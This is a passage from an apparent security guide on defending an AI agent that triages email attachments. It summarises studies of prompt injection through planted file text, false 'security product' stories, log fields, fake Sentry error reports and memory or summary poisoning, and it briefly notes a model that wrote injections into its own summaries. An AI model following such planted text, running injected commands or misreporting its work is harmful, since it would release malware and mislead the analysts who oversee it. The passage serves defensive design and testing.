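- Tainted-state promotion: the agent saves a guess and later treats it as confirmed, without new evidence.

The test programs are harmless Linux programs, such as file parsers and encoders. Each has a clean version, a control version with harmless extra content, and an adversarial version with planted content. All three give the same results on a fixed set of inputs, so the program's behaviour in those tests cannot explain why a model judges the adversarial version differently. Another version supports a true claim, to test whether a defence also rejects true claims.

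In the first of three studies, Santos-Grueiro made 11,520 calls to four models. One setup combined stricter instructions, structured records, redaction of suspicious text and a validator for the finished answer. With this setup, the planted content succeeded in 28 of 480 cases, compared with 38 of 480 without protection. The validator stopped none of these 28. In 25 cases it checked a different part of the answer, and in the other three it did not check the relevant field. A team that adds a validator should therefore test it on answers known to be false.

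The other two studies tested specific controls on 20 and 16 new programs, with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

### The four controls

Santos-Grueiro's defence, RARE-Guard, gives every record a short identifier. A table outside the model lists who made each record, who controls its content, where in the program it came from and which other records it derives from. The model cites records by identifier but cannot edit the table, so it cannot make evidence look stronger by describing it differently.

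Four controls use this table:

- Tool Authorization checks each proposed tool call against fixed rules, like the tool mediator in the mail lab.
- Support Gate checks that a claim has the right kind of evidence. A string proves only that the string is present. To show that a program can do something, the agent needs code that does it and that the program can reach. To show that the program did it, the agent needs a recorded event.
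- Provenance Gate adds a rule that several views of the same thing count once.
- State Gate preserves the status of a claim when the agent saves it. To upgrade a guess to a fact, the agent needs new evidence.

Before any of these controls act, the framework presents the sample's content to the model as data, separate from the analyst's instructions. Santos-Grueiro calls this Data-Only rendering.

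When the model makes a claim about a program, Support Gate and Provenance Gate decide its status in six steps:

1. Look up every record the model cited. If one does not exist, reject the claim as insufficiently supported.
2. Discard records that do not support the claim or are of the wrong kind.
3. Count the remaining records. If there are too few, downgrade the claim.
4. Group records that come from the same place in the program or from the same event.
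5. Group records that come from different places but derive from a common source.
6. Count the groups against the same threshold. If there are enough, validate the claim. Otherwise, downgrade it.

A downgraded claim can stay in the case file as a hypothesis, so an analyst can still follow it up.

### One string seen by three tools

Suppose the false invoice contains the web address of a real supplier. Ghidra shows the address in the decompiled code, and two other analysis tools, r2pipe and angr, report it too. The agent claims that the program can send data to the supplier and cites all three records. Analysts who believed this might block a legitimate company's domain.

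Suppose also that the three records pass the checks in step 2 and that the rule requires two. Support Gate counts three records and validates the claim. Provenance Gate finds that all three lead to the same place in the program, counts them as one, and downgrades the claim. If the sandbox had logged a connection to that address, the log entry would form a second group.

Comparing locations is not always enough. In 8 of the 16 programs in the last study, the tools gave different locations for records that came from the same source. Grouping by location alone let through every false claim in those programs. Step 5 caught these claims because the table also recorded how each tool had derived its output.

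### What the controls achieved

| Test | Without the added control | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposes the planted unsafe action | 35 of 40 | 15 of 40 with Data-Only rendering |
| Framework allows those 15 proposals | Not tested | 0 of 15 with Tool Authorization |
| False claims validated, 20 programs | 23 of 40 with Support Gate | 0 of 40 with Provenance Gate |
| False claims validated, three tools' output merged | 32 of 32 with Support Gate | 0 of 32 with Provenance Gate |
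| True claims validated, both studies | 72 of 72 with Support Gate | 72 of 72 with Provenance Gate |

The models never proposed the unsafe action when given clean programs, so the planted content must have caused the 35 proposals. Tool Authorization also allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. But the models completed only 8 of those 40 tasks, so permission to run the right tool does not guarantee a good analysis.

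Both gates judged the same answers with the same citations, so any difference in their decisions comes from the gates themselves. When Santos-Grueiro erased the links between records, Provenance Gate made the same decisions as Support Gate in all 384 cases. Provenance Gate's improvement therefore depends entirely on the provenance table. If a framework flattens tool output into plain text, as many general-purpose agents do, a later check cannot reliably restore those links.

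It seems better to keep several tools and record how their outputs are related than to avoid repeated evidence by using only one. With a single tool, Support Gate validated none of the false claims but missed many true ones. It validated 16 of 16 true claims with Ghidra, 9 of 16 with r2pipe and 5 of 16 with angr. With the tools merged, it validated all 32.

The final report also needs a control. Provenance Gate downgraded all 32 false claims, but the models repeated them all in a free-text field that the gate did not check. Santos-Grueiro fixed this with a program that writes the report only from claims that have passed through the gates and states each claim's final status. General-purpose frameworks usually present the model's last message as the result. The mail agent's tickets should instead take their factual fields from the checked claims, and analysts should never see an unchecked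 summary beside those fields.

### What the study leaves open

The programs were small, synthetic and harmless, and the agent had only two turns and a short list of tools. Real malware hides its code, and a long investigation gives an attacker more chances. The results show that the rules work when someone has recorded the right links, but not how often a lab would manage to record them.

No evidence yet shows that State Gate prevents a false upgrade. No model sent a request to confirm a saved guess without new evidence, so the gate had nothing to refuse. The gate did preserve the status of all 16 saved items.

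Tool Authorization also had nothing to refuse in the last study. The planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The evidence that Tool Authorization blocks unsafe proposals therefore comes only from the earlier 15.

Repetition does not cause every error. Both gates validated the false claim in 6 of 32 clean cases and 4 of 32 controls, even though nobody was attacking. Separate groups may also share an unrecorded source, and one attacker can plant evidence in several places.

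RARE-Guard's rules suit claims that a program does something, but the mail agent's most dangerous claim is that a program does nothing harmful, which no amount of supporting text can establish. Everything in the file also comes from the sender, so by the reasoning in step 5 it counts as a single source. The agent therefore needs at least one piece of evidence that does not come from the sender before a release.

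### A false product story

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how well a sender can mislead a model with a plausible story. They added a small block of text to real malware, which the program never runs. The text presents the malware as a security product testing itself and gives the model no orders. Such a product could plausibly capture the screen or watch other programs, so the text explains the suspicious functions instead of hiding them.

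Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs as malicious before they were altered. Three models then received the altered versions of those 35.

| Model | Called benign | Called anything less than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 (85.7%) | 31 of 35 (88.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 (71.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 (42.9%) |

A direct order to call the file benign changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts to benign. A test that used only such orders would have made Gemini look safe.

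The other two models never cleared a file, but a downgrade from malicious to suspicious can still help an attacker, because analysts usually start with the files rated worst. The last column probably overstates this effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files by Gemini's original verdicts, and the column therefore includes any file that another model had rated below malicious from the start. They report nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro rated suspicious both before and after the change.

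The story worked best when it explained what the program did. A vague claim that the file was an academic sample turned 40% of Gemini's verdicts benign. A claim of authorised penetration testing turned 51%, and the security-product story turned 83%. On Linux malware, much of it built to take over small devices, a similar story misled Gemini in only 16 of 40 cases. Choi and colleagues suggest that such programs are less believable as security products.

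Asking the model to be skeptical helped, but not enough. Choi and colleagues told Gemini that an attacker controls a file's strings and metadata, and that it must verify anything a file claims about itself. In a new comparison on the same 35 files, this reduced benign verdicts from 29 to 15. If all of the mail agent's 100 daily malicious attachments contained such a story, an agent using this model would still call 43 of them benign at that 43% error rate.

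ESET recommends that no single model have sole authority to call code safe, and these results support that. If the lab had taken the strictest verdict of the three models, it would not have called any of the 35 files benign. But Choi and colleagues did not adapt the story to defeat all three models. An attacker could do so, and each model would still be reading the same text from the same sender.

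Such text can also affect traditional scanners. Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 original programs but missed 10 of those 39 after the story was added. Defender doesn't read the story as a person would, so the added content probably altered the files enough to interfere with Defender's matching rules.

The experiment is small, each model judged each file only once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. The models also had no detonation results or verified signatures, which a lab can add.

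### Signature and metadata checks outside the model

A software publisher can sign a program with a secret key. The signature comes with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the publisher's identity. Windows programs store the signature in a dedicated part of the file, so software can check it without a model.

A program can also contain the words "signed by" and a famous name without having any signature. To a model that receives a list of strings, this may look like evidence. Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check such claims first and pass the results to the model in separate fields. In the mail lab, the checker would work like this:

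1. Read the signature from its proper place in the file and ignore any text about signatures.
2. Confirm that the signature matches the file's content and that the issuer has not revoked the certificate.
3. Compare the name on the certificate with the company that the file claims to come from.
4. Compare the file's name, size and version format with known releases of the claimed product.
5. Mark each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted.

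A mismatch in these checks is a good reason for suspicion, but a match proves very little because the sender can choose a version number, date and file name that fit a real product. Choi and colleagues did this in their attack. They propose these checks but have not tested a complete system that uses them.

Even a genuine signature doesn't show that a program is harmless. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal service that signed other criminals' malware. Fox Tempest obtained certificates through Microsoft's own signing service, very likely with stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours. Customers paid thousands of dollars for the service, and some of the signed malware was disguised as Microsoft Teams and other familiar programs.

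The service had operated since at least May 2025 when Microsoft disrupted it in May 2026. Microsoft has revoked more than 1,000 of the service's certificates, but revocation comes too late for someone who has already opened the file. If the false invoice had been signed with a fresh certificate, a checker could have correctly reported the signature as valid.

The mail lab should therefore check who signed the program as well as whether the signature is valid. A short list of suppliers that send programs by mail would exclude most stolen identities. It would not help if criminals stole the identity of a supplier on the list, so a signed program still needs detonation and an analyst's decision.

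### What may count in a file's favour

People who send malware want it to look harmless and have little reason to make it look worse. The simplest verdict rule is therefore that content the sender controls may count against a file but never in its favor.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can prove | May it support a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and text in the file | Sender | The file contains them | No |
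| Code that the program can reach | Sender | The program can do what that code does | No, because other code may be harmful |
| A quiet detonation | Sender, through the program | Nothing harmful happened in that run | No |
| A valid signature | Certificate holder and issuer | Whose certificate signed the file, and that its content has not changed since | Only from a listed supplier, and not alone |
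| An earlier analysis of the identical file | The service or team that analysed it | What that analysis found | Yes, if the lab trusts the method |
| The mail server's delivery record | The company's mail server | Which system delivered the message | Only with other evidence, because attackers can hijack real accounts |

A detonation that the sandbox could not complete belongs with the quiet ones. Both leave the question open.

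An earlier analysis of the file may also be unreliable. Some threat-intelligence services use language models to describe files. If one of those models has processed the same false story from the sender, its favourable description is not independent evidence. The lab should accept a benign record only if it includes how the service reached its conclusion, and should not treat a missing record as evidence either way.

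The rule applies only to the verdict. Claims in the ticket still have to pass through the gates.

### When the model gives no usable verdict

The agent sometimes fails to produce any verdict. Attackers try to cause this with fake system messages, like those in macOS.Gaslight, and forbidden requests, like the one in GuardBreaker. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent may fail silently and report the task as complete.

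Ordinary error handling can miss a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal from the company's safety classifiers arrives as a successful response, sometimes with no content, and only the stop reason field identifies it as a refusal. A program that checks for network errors and then searches the text for the word "malicious" would find neither.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists other ways for a response to end early, such as reaching the output limit or filling the context. A model can also end its turn normally and return nothing. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that forces answers into a fixed format, but a refusal or a length limit can still leave the framework without a valid answer. A separate field in OpenAI's responses gives the reason an answer is incomplete, such as a content filter.

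The framework should accept a verdict only if the response ended normally, matches the required format and cites records that exist. It should treat any other response as "undecided" and keep the message in quarantine.

| What happened | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The provider or model refused | Discard any partial answer; try one approved alternative model | An analyst reviews the file |
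| The answer reached the length limit | Repeat with a higher limit | An analyst reviews the file |
| The file filled the context, or a tool cut it short | Analyse it in parts and record which parts the model has read | An analyst reviews the file |
| The answer is empty or in the wrong format | Ask once more in a new session | An analyst reviews the file |
| The agent, a tool or the sandbox crashed | Restart once from a clean copy | An analyst reviews the file, and engineers examine the crash |
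| The answer is vague or cites no evidence | Reject it and ask once more | An analyst reviews the file |
| The model reports low confidence | Run any remaining tests | An analyst reviews the file |

Vague answers need their own row because the stop reason does not reveal them. Requiring the model to cite evidence for each claim should expose many of them.

Anthropic advises developers to discard any text that arrives before a refusal, because the text is incomplete. That advice is right for verdicts, but the text may still give an analyst a lead, as it would have in Cohen's Shai-Hulud test.

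Trying another model after a refusal also carries a risk. Anthropic can automatically pass the refused request to a different model, which may be less capable. An attacker could exploit this by including one passage that makes the first model refuse and a false story that misleads the second. The lab should choose the alternative model itself and test it as thoroughly as the main one. A benign verdict from the alternative model should not be enough to release a file automatically.

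The framework also needs to record which model gave each answer. After a refusal, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the alternative model for about an hour. Those responses contain no new refusal marker, so anyone relying on a log of refusals alone would attribute them to the wrong model. Starting a new conversation for each attachment limits this rerouting to one case.

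Low confidence scores can help identify files that a person should review. In the ALIBI experiment, GPT-5.5 Pro's stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074, on a scale from 0 to 1, for files that it still called malicious. A drop like this can push a file below a threshold and send it to a person. But Gemini returned its false benign verdicts with high confidence, so a high score should never replace a missing test.

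If refusals left 5% of the 1,000 attachments without a usable verdict, analysts would need more than four hours a day to review those 50 files at five minutes each. The lab can reduce this work by letting other tools finish first. Cohen points out that several features of the Shai-Hulud file, such as an unexpected installation script, would reveal it without any model. If a tool proves that a refused file is malicious, the lab can block it without analyst review. Analysts should then start with any remaining files that contain text designed to cause a refusal.

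### The mail agent's decision table

The mediator starts at the top of this table and applies the first row that fits.

| Model | Signature, origin and earlier records | Detonation | Human review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any verdict or none | A trusted analysis found this exact file malicious | Not needed | None | Block |
| Any verdict or none | Any | Clearly malicious activity | None before blocking | Block and write a ticket |
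| Any verdict or none | A contradicted claim of identity, or an injection alert | Quiet or incomplete | Required | Quarantine until an analyst decides |
| No usable verdict, or low confidence | Any | Quiet or incomplete | Required | Quarantine as undecided |
| Malicious or suspicious | Any | Quiet or incomplete | Required | Quarantine until an analyst decides |
| Benign | A trusted analysis found this exact file benign | Not needed | None | Release |
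| Benign | A document from an established contact, fully read, with no scripts, links or embedded files | Not needed | None | Release |
| Benign | A program with a valid signature from a listed supplier | Quiet and complete | Required | An analyst decides |
| Benign | Any other document | Quiet or incomplete | Only if the recipient needs the original | Deliver a copy made of page images |
| Benign | Any other program or script | Quiet or incomplete | Only if the recipient asks for it | Quarantine |

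The page images let ordinary mail through without requiring the lab to trust the original document. A page image can't run a script, but it can still contain a fraudulent request for payment. The lab should produce the images in a sandbox, because opening the original document could trigger an attack.

A document counts as "fully read" only if the lab's own tools parse all of it and report that it contains no active content. The model's statement that it saw no scripts is not enough. If the tools can't parse a section, the document moves down to the row for other documents.

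Suppose the false invoice is presented as a security product and has a valid three-day certificate in another company's name. The model accepts this description, and the program does nothing in the sandbox. The checker detects that the certificate does not match the claimed maker, so under the third row, the file goes to an analyst.

A more careful attacker would write a story that fits the certificate. The checker would then find no contradiction, but the last row would keep the program in quarantine because the signer would not be on the list of suppliers. To get further, the attacker would need a certificate in a listed supplier's name and would still have to persuade the analyst.

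## Keeping logs and memory that can be trusted

If a false invoice gets past the verdict rules, staff need to find out how, and whether the same trick worked on other files. A log of tool calls often won't show this, because the sender influences the model through the text it reads, and every call that follows may look normal. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that logs of final suggestions and user actions do not show how someone manipulated the context in between.

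In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) present software that writes a record whenever text enters the model's context, moves into memory or leads to an action. They tested it on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as an injection or a reused approval.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
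|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing format (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Full records, checked by ordinary software | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full records, with added checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to catch, so 98.3% is close to a best case. Their results with fields removed are more informative. Without the links between each piece of text and its source, the software identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of faulty runs.

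### What to record

| Record | Why staff need it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the attachment and of every file unpacked from it | Ties the case to exact files |
| Exact text sent to the model, and its reply | Shows what remained after filtering and shortening |
| Model version, prompt version and settings | The provider may change the model behind a name |
| Each tool call as proposed, authorised and executed | Separates what the model wanted from what happened |
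| Identity: the agent, and the person or system it acts for | Shows whose permissions the agent used |
| Source of each piece of text, and who controls its content | Lets staff trace a bad decision back to the sender |
| Evidence cited, and the result of each check | Shows why a claim passed |
| Verdict, the mediator's decision and any analyst's approval | Shows who released or held the message |

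Staff cannot recreate a missing reply by running the case again. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that results varied between repetitions even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, so 50 per attachment would add about 26 MB a day for the mail agent. The exact text, at 300 KB per attachment, would take up 300 MB a day, or about 110 GB a year, which is still cheap to store.

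### Three entries for each tool call

The framework should log a call when the model proposes it, when the mediator decides on it and when a tool runs it. Mismatches between these entries reveal different problems:

- A proposal that the mediator refused may be the only trace of a hijack.
- An authorisation without an execution means that a tool crashed or never started. The release rule must not treat that test as complete.
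- An execution without an authorisation means that something bypassed the mediator.
- Two executions under one authorisation point to a retry or a replay. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that used a single approval several times after a crash or a change of plan. They recommend counting executions in a store outside the prompt.

Many existing logs lack these details. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which researchers replayed agents' logs through a rule checker. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded timestamps. The checker caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

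### A record the agent cannot change

A hijacked agent with write access to the log could invent an approval or erase a refusal. Even without an attack, a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Ordinary software should therefore write every entry.

In the mail lab, all questions to the model pass through the gateway, which can save the exact text without relying on the agent's machine. The mediator, the tools machine and the detonation controller send their own entries to a separate log collector, which accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones. The agent's machine has no connection to the collector, so the mediator has to run on a different machine.

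A hash chain makes later changes visible:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one built into entry 41. But an intruder who controls the collector could recalculate the whole chain, and deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The collector should therefore send its latest hash and entry count to another machine every few minutes.

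Shah and Kathrotia leave two attacks unsolved. An attacker can steer the agent onto a route that nobody logs, or flood the log with events. The lab's short list of permitted connections helps against unlogged routes. The lab can counter flooding by limiting the log entries per case and quarantining any attachment that exceeds the limit.

### A worked log

Suppose the false invoice contains a fake note from the lab saying that the file to analyse has moved to case 212, and no filter flags it. The log below omits the chain hashes and starts after the agent has unpacked the archive.

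| No. | Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 09:14:20 | Mediator | Proposal A: extract strings from the program in case 417 |
| 15 | 09:14:20 | Mediator | A allowed: permitted tool, current case |
| 16 | 09:14:23 | Tools machine | A executed; output saved as text T7, content controlled by the sender |
| 17 | 09:14:24 | Gateway | Model call with T7; model and prompt versions, exact input and reply saved; identity: mail agent, for the intake service |
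| 18 | 09:14:31 | Mediator | Proposal B: extract strings from case 212 |
| 19 | 09:14:31 | Mediator | B refused: the token covers case 417 only; injection alert raised |
| 20 | 09:14:40 | Mediator | Proposal C: detonate the program in case 417 |
| 21 | 09:14:40 | Mediator | C allowed: first run for this case |
| 22 | 09:19:42 | Detonation controller | C executed; quiet run, report saved as T8 |
| 23 | 09:19:43 | Gateway | Model call with T7 and T8; versions, input, reply and identity saved as before |
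| 24 | 09:19:55 | Mediator | Proposal D: verdict "benign", citing T7 |
| 25 | 09:19:55 | Mediator | Release refused because of the alert; quarantine authorised until an analyst decides |
| 26 | 09:19:56 | Gateway | Quarantine executed; mail system confirmed |

If the log recorded only executed calls, it would contain just entries 16, 22 and 26, which look like a routine case. The full log shows that the model requested another customer's file seven seconds after it received T7, and later based its verdict on the same text.

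The order of events makes T7 the likely cause but does not prove it. An analyst can test this by rerunning the case several times with the passage and several times without it. If the request for case 212 appears only with the passage, the analyst can search the log for other attachments that contain the same passage.

### Attacks through logs and alerts

Logs are also hostile input. Anyone who tries to log in to a server chooses the user name that the server records, and anyone who requests a web page chooses the address and the browser description. An agent that triages alerts then reads these values. Decoy systems increase this exposure, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), because an attacker can write to them and expect a defender to read what was written.

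LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows that text in one log field can make a model report a false source address. Its examples are a web request, a failed remote login and a failed Windows login. In the Windows example, the model also named the wrong computer, which could send analysts to investigate a machine that nobody had attacked. LevelBlue gives one example of each and doesn't name the models, so the examples show only that the attack is possible.

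Length limits may not help. The documented limit for a Windows user name was 20 characters, but LevelBlue's test event recorded 120 characters in the user name and another 120 in the domain. Microsoft decided this did not need an immediate fix, according to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured attack success rates with GPT-4o mini and 120 malicious log entries per test. An attack on classification succeeded if the model called the entry benign. An attack on a summary also succeeded if the model left out the attack or played it down.

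| Text in the log | Model's task | No defence | Fields labelled as untrusted | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority | Classify | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Imitation of the log's structure | Classify | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| False claim of authority | Summarise | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Imitation of the log's structure | Summarise | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |

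Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. Summaries were more vulnerable. The undefended model's wrong summaries almost never contained the word "benign", so a monitor that looks for false benign labels would miss nearly all of these attacks. The logs were synthetic and the model is small and old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

Agents that can run commands face a greater risk. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs containing planted repair instructions. When the prompt allowed repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. When the prompt told the models only to investigate, the rate was 2% or less for every model except Llama, which still ran the command in 30% of trials.

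Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious address from a planted command but still ran the rest. Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text when it appeared without the surrounding log format.

### Agentjacking and Ghostjacking

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) applies the idea to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites publish a Sentry key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. In what Tenet calls Agentjacking, an attacker uses this key to submit a fake error with a "resolution" that contains a command. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the errors reported in Sentry, the agent retrieves the fake report through MCP, mistakes the resolution for Sentry's own advice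 and runs the command with the developer's permissions.

Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on planted errors in controlled tests. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. It does not give the number of trials or the models, so the rate is hard to compare with others. The exposed organisations are only potential targets, since the key is public by design and an attack also needs a developer whose agent reads the error reports and can run commands.

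According to The Next Web, Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible", and blocked one string instead. Tenet, which specialises in securing agents, argues that only a check at run time can stop the attack. That claim seems too strong, because a sandbox without the developer's keys would at least prevent the theft.

In August, Tenet presented a follow-up called Ghostjacking. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes how a firewall correctly blocks a web request but records its text, and an agent that later reviews the log acts on that text. All the reported attacks were laboratory tests. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) reports Tenet's estimate that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable.

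The mail agent has no tool that could run such a command, but its engineers may have one. If a malformed attachment crashes the unpacker, the error message may include a file name that the sender chose. An engineer who asks a coding agent to fix the crash would then give the sender's text to an agent that can run shell commands.

### Handling log text safely

The logging software should store each value in its own field, record who controls it, and escape line breaks, control characters and the symbols that separate fields. Escaping encodes these characters so that other programs treat them as ordinary text, which prevents a user name from ending its field and starting a false entry. This protects the structure of the log, but text inside a field can still mislead the model. In the worst of Pandey and Bhujang's tests, attacks still succeeded 75% of the time when labelled fields were the only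 defence.

An agent that triages alerts should first receive values the company's own systems measured, such as times and network addresses. It should read the attacker's text only when the case requires it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite specific fields whenever it judges an alert benign. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests checking whether different kinds of monitoring data agree, but warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong.

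Log viewers should, like tickets, show plain text without live links, and they should not load remote images. The fake Sentry report used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and code, according to SC Media's *agentjacking attack exploits ai coding tools with fake error reports*. A viewer that renders Markdown can make an attacker's paragraph look like part of the product.

A complete log also contains confidential contracts and perhaps live credentials, so it needs protection of its own:

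- **Credentials.** The gateway removes keys and tokens before it writes an entry, and records an identifier for each token instead.
- **Full text.** The collector encrypts it and keeps it apart from the short records. Most staff need only the short records, and the collector logs every access to the text.
- **Identifiers.** Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which use a secret key, so that someone who steals the log cannot test guesses against them. Sample hashes should stay in ordinary form because analysts look them up elsewhere.
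- **Samples.** The lab stores them in encrypted archives, so that nobody opens one by accident and no virus scanner deletes the evidence.

Thirty days of retention would probably be too short, because insider incidents take an average of 67 days to contain. The lab could start with 90 days for the full text and a year for the short records, then adjust both to its legal duties. Shah and Kathrotia add an exception for text the agent used to write a stored memory. The lab has to keep that text for as long as the memory exists.

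### What a summary drops

A long case can fill the model's context. Many frameworks then have a model summarise the earlier conversation and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Compaction can lose the user's restrictions. In one benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept 17% of them on average. Copying the restrictions into a separate list before summarising preserved most of them.

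Compaction can also remove the label that marks text as untrusted. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the framework inserted the model's summary as a message from the user, so anything the summary had kept from files and web pages became part of that message.

They tested the consequences with Progent, software that derives an agent's permissions from the user's request:

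1. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, written by an attacker, states a different account number but contains no instruction.
3. The framework compacts the conversation.
4. The user asks the agent to pay the rent.

Progent never allowed a payment to the attacker's account when it based permissions on the user's own words, but it allowed one in 91% of cases when it based them on the summary. With a newer model writing the permissions, that figure was 59%. The summarising models marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they mostly left false data unmarked.

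Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. For any check that sees only text and not who wrote it:

P(accept genuine record) − P(accept forged record) ≤ d

Here d measures how much the genuine and forged texts differ statistically, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If d is 0.1, a check that accepts 90% of genuine records will also accept at least 80% of forged ones. An attacker who copies the usual format closely can reduce d to nearly 0.

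Their remedy lets the agent read the summary, but the software that sets permissions receives only the user's messages, each cryptographically tagged on arrival. In 40 test cases, seven attacks succeeded without the remedy, and none succeeded with it, even though the agent still read the summary. Since October 2026, Codex's reviewer has also attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

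The mail agent's permissions come from fixed rules, so a summary cannot extend them, but it can still distort the verdict, for example by turning "the file contains the words 'signed by'" into "the file is signed". The lab should therefore avoid compaction. When the agent analyses a long file in parts, it can save its findings in fixed fields, each with a link to the original text. Any summary the lab does use should carry the lowest trust label of the material it summarizes, as in FIDES.

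### How one case can mislead the next

Some agents save lessons from finished cases. Suppose text in the false invoice describes it as a supplier's billing program that does nothing until the customer enters a licence number. The agent saves a note that this supplier's programs are normally inactive in the sandbox. The next day, it analyses a different file labelled as coming from the same supplier and treats the file's inactivity as expected, even if that file contains no prompt injection.

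Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions in it and later recalled them on other websites. They also report that when software merged old memories, a claim survived but lost the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed.

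Errors can enter memory without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite work in which agents recorded permissions that nobody had granted. They also cite an OpenAI report on a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries, and a proof by Louck (2026) that once untrusted text has passed through a summary or a trusted tool, later checks of a memory's content or derivation are not reliable. The framework therefore has to record each memory's origin when saving it.

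Memories can also become outdated. Shah and Kathrotia report that once facts had reversed, agents that only added memories did worse than agents with no memory. Deleting contradicted entries kept the agents' accuracy up.

### What may persist between cases

An agent that triages attachments is probably safest if it cannot write to its own memory. It starts each attachment with an empty context and reads from a small reference store that staff maintain.

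| Item | May it persist? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and final decision of a case | Yes | The mediator writes it, with who decided and on what evidence |
| List of approved suppliers | Yes | Staff edit it, and each entry has an owner and an expiry date |
| Technical advice, such as which tool opens a format | Yes | An engineer has tested it on a harmless file |
| Suspicion about a sender or address | For a few days | It stays marked as unconfirmed, as Santos-Grueiro's State Gate requires, and cannot block a supplier alone |
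| Claim that a sender or type of file is safe | Only if an analyst writes it | It never replaces the tests for a new file |
| The agent's own notes and summaries | No | They stay in the case file for analysts |
| Text from a sample | No | It stays in the encrypted case archive |

A company that hosts its own model should also start a new server session for each attachment, because servers keep some of a model's working state to save time. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, state left over from a cancelled step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the cancelled text.

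Every use of a stored item needs its own log entry. If an analyst finds that a stored item about a supplier was wrong for three days, they can use the log to find the few attachments, out of 3,000, whose verdicts relied on it. The lab then removes the item and anything derived from it, and runs those cases again.

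## Testing whether the design holds

A log helps staff investigate an attack after it happens. Before the mail agent handles real mail, the team can look for weaknesses by attacking it with test files whose correct results they already know.

### One file with and without the attack

The basic test uses two versions of the same file. The clean version contains nothing aimed at an AI reader, although it can still be malware. The hostile version is identical except for one added element, such as a false product story. If the agent repeatedly gets the clean version right and the hostile version wrong, the added element is very likely the cause.

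*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses exams to explain the advantage of comparing results on the same questions. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The same gap is stronger evidence when both candidates take the same exam. Averaging repeated answers to the same questions makes it possible to detect even smaller differences.

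A third version, with harmless text of the same length, shows whether extra text alone confuses the agent. RARE-Bench includes such a control.

Before the test, the team writes down the correct verdict for each file and an observable event that counts as a successful attack, such as the release of the message. This keeps testers from deciding afterwards how to count an ambiguous result.

The team also has to check in the log that the attack reached the model. If Ghidra cut off the planted string, the trial does not measure the model's resistance. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) give an example from software testing in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. They repeated the tests on 281 coding-agent solutions that had already passed, this time with network access disabled, and none failed. But disabling it changed the test conditions for only 59 of the solutions, so the other 222 could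 not have revealed a problem.

### Four separate scores

A single attack success rate hides which part of the design stopped an attack, so the team should keep four scores.

| Score | Question | Where to find the answer |
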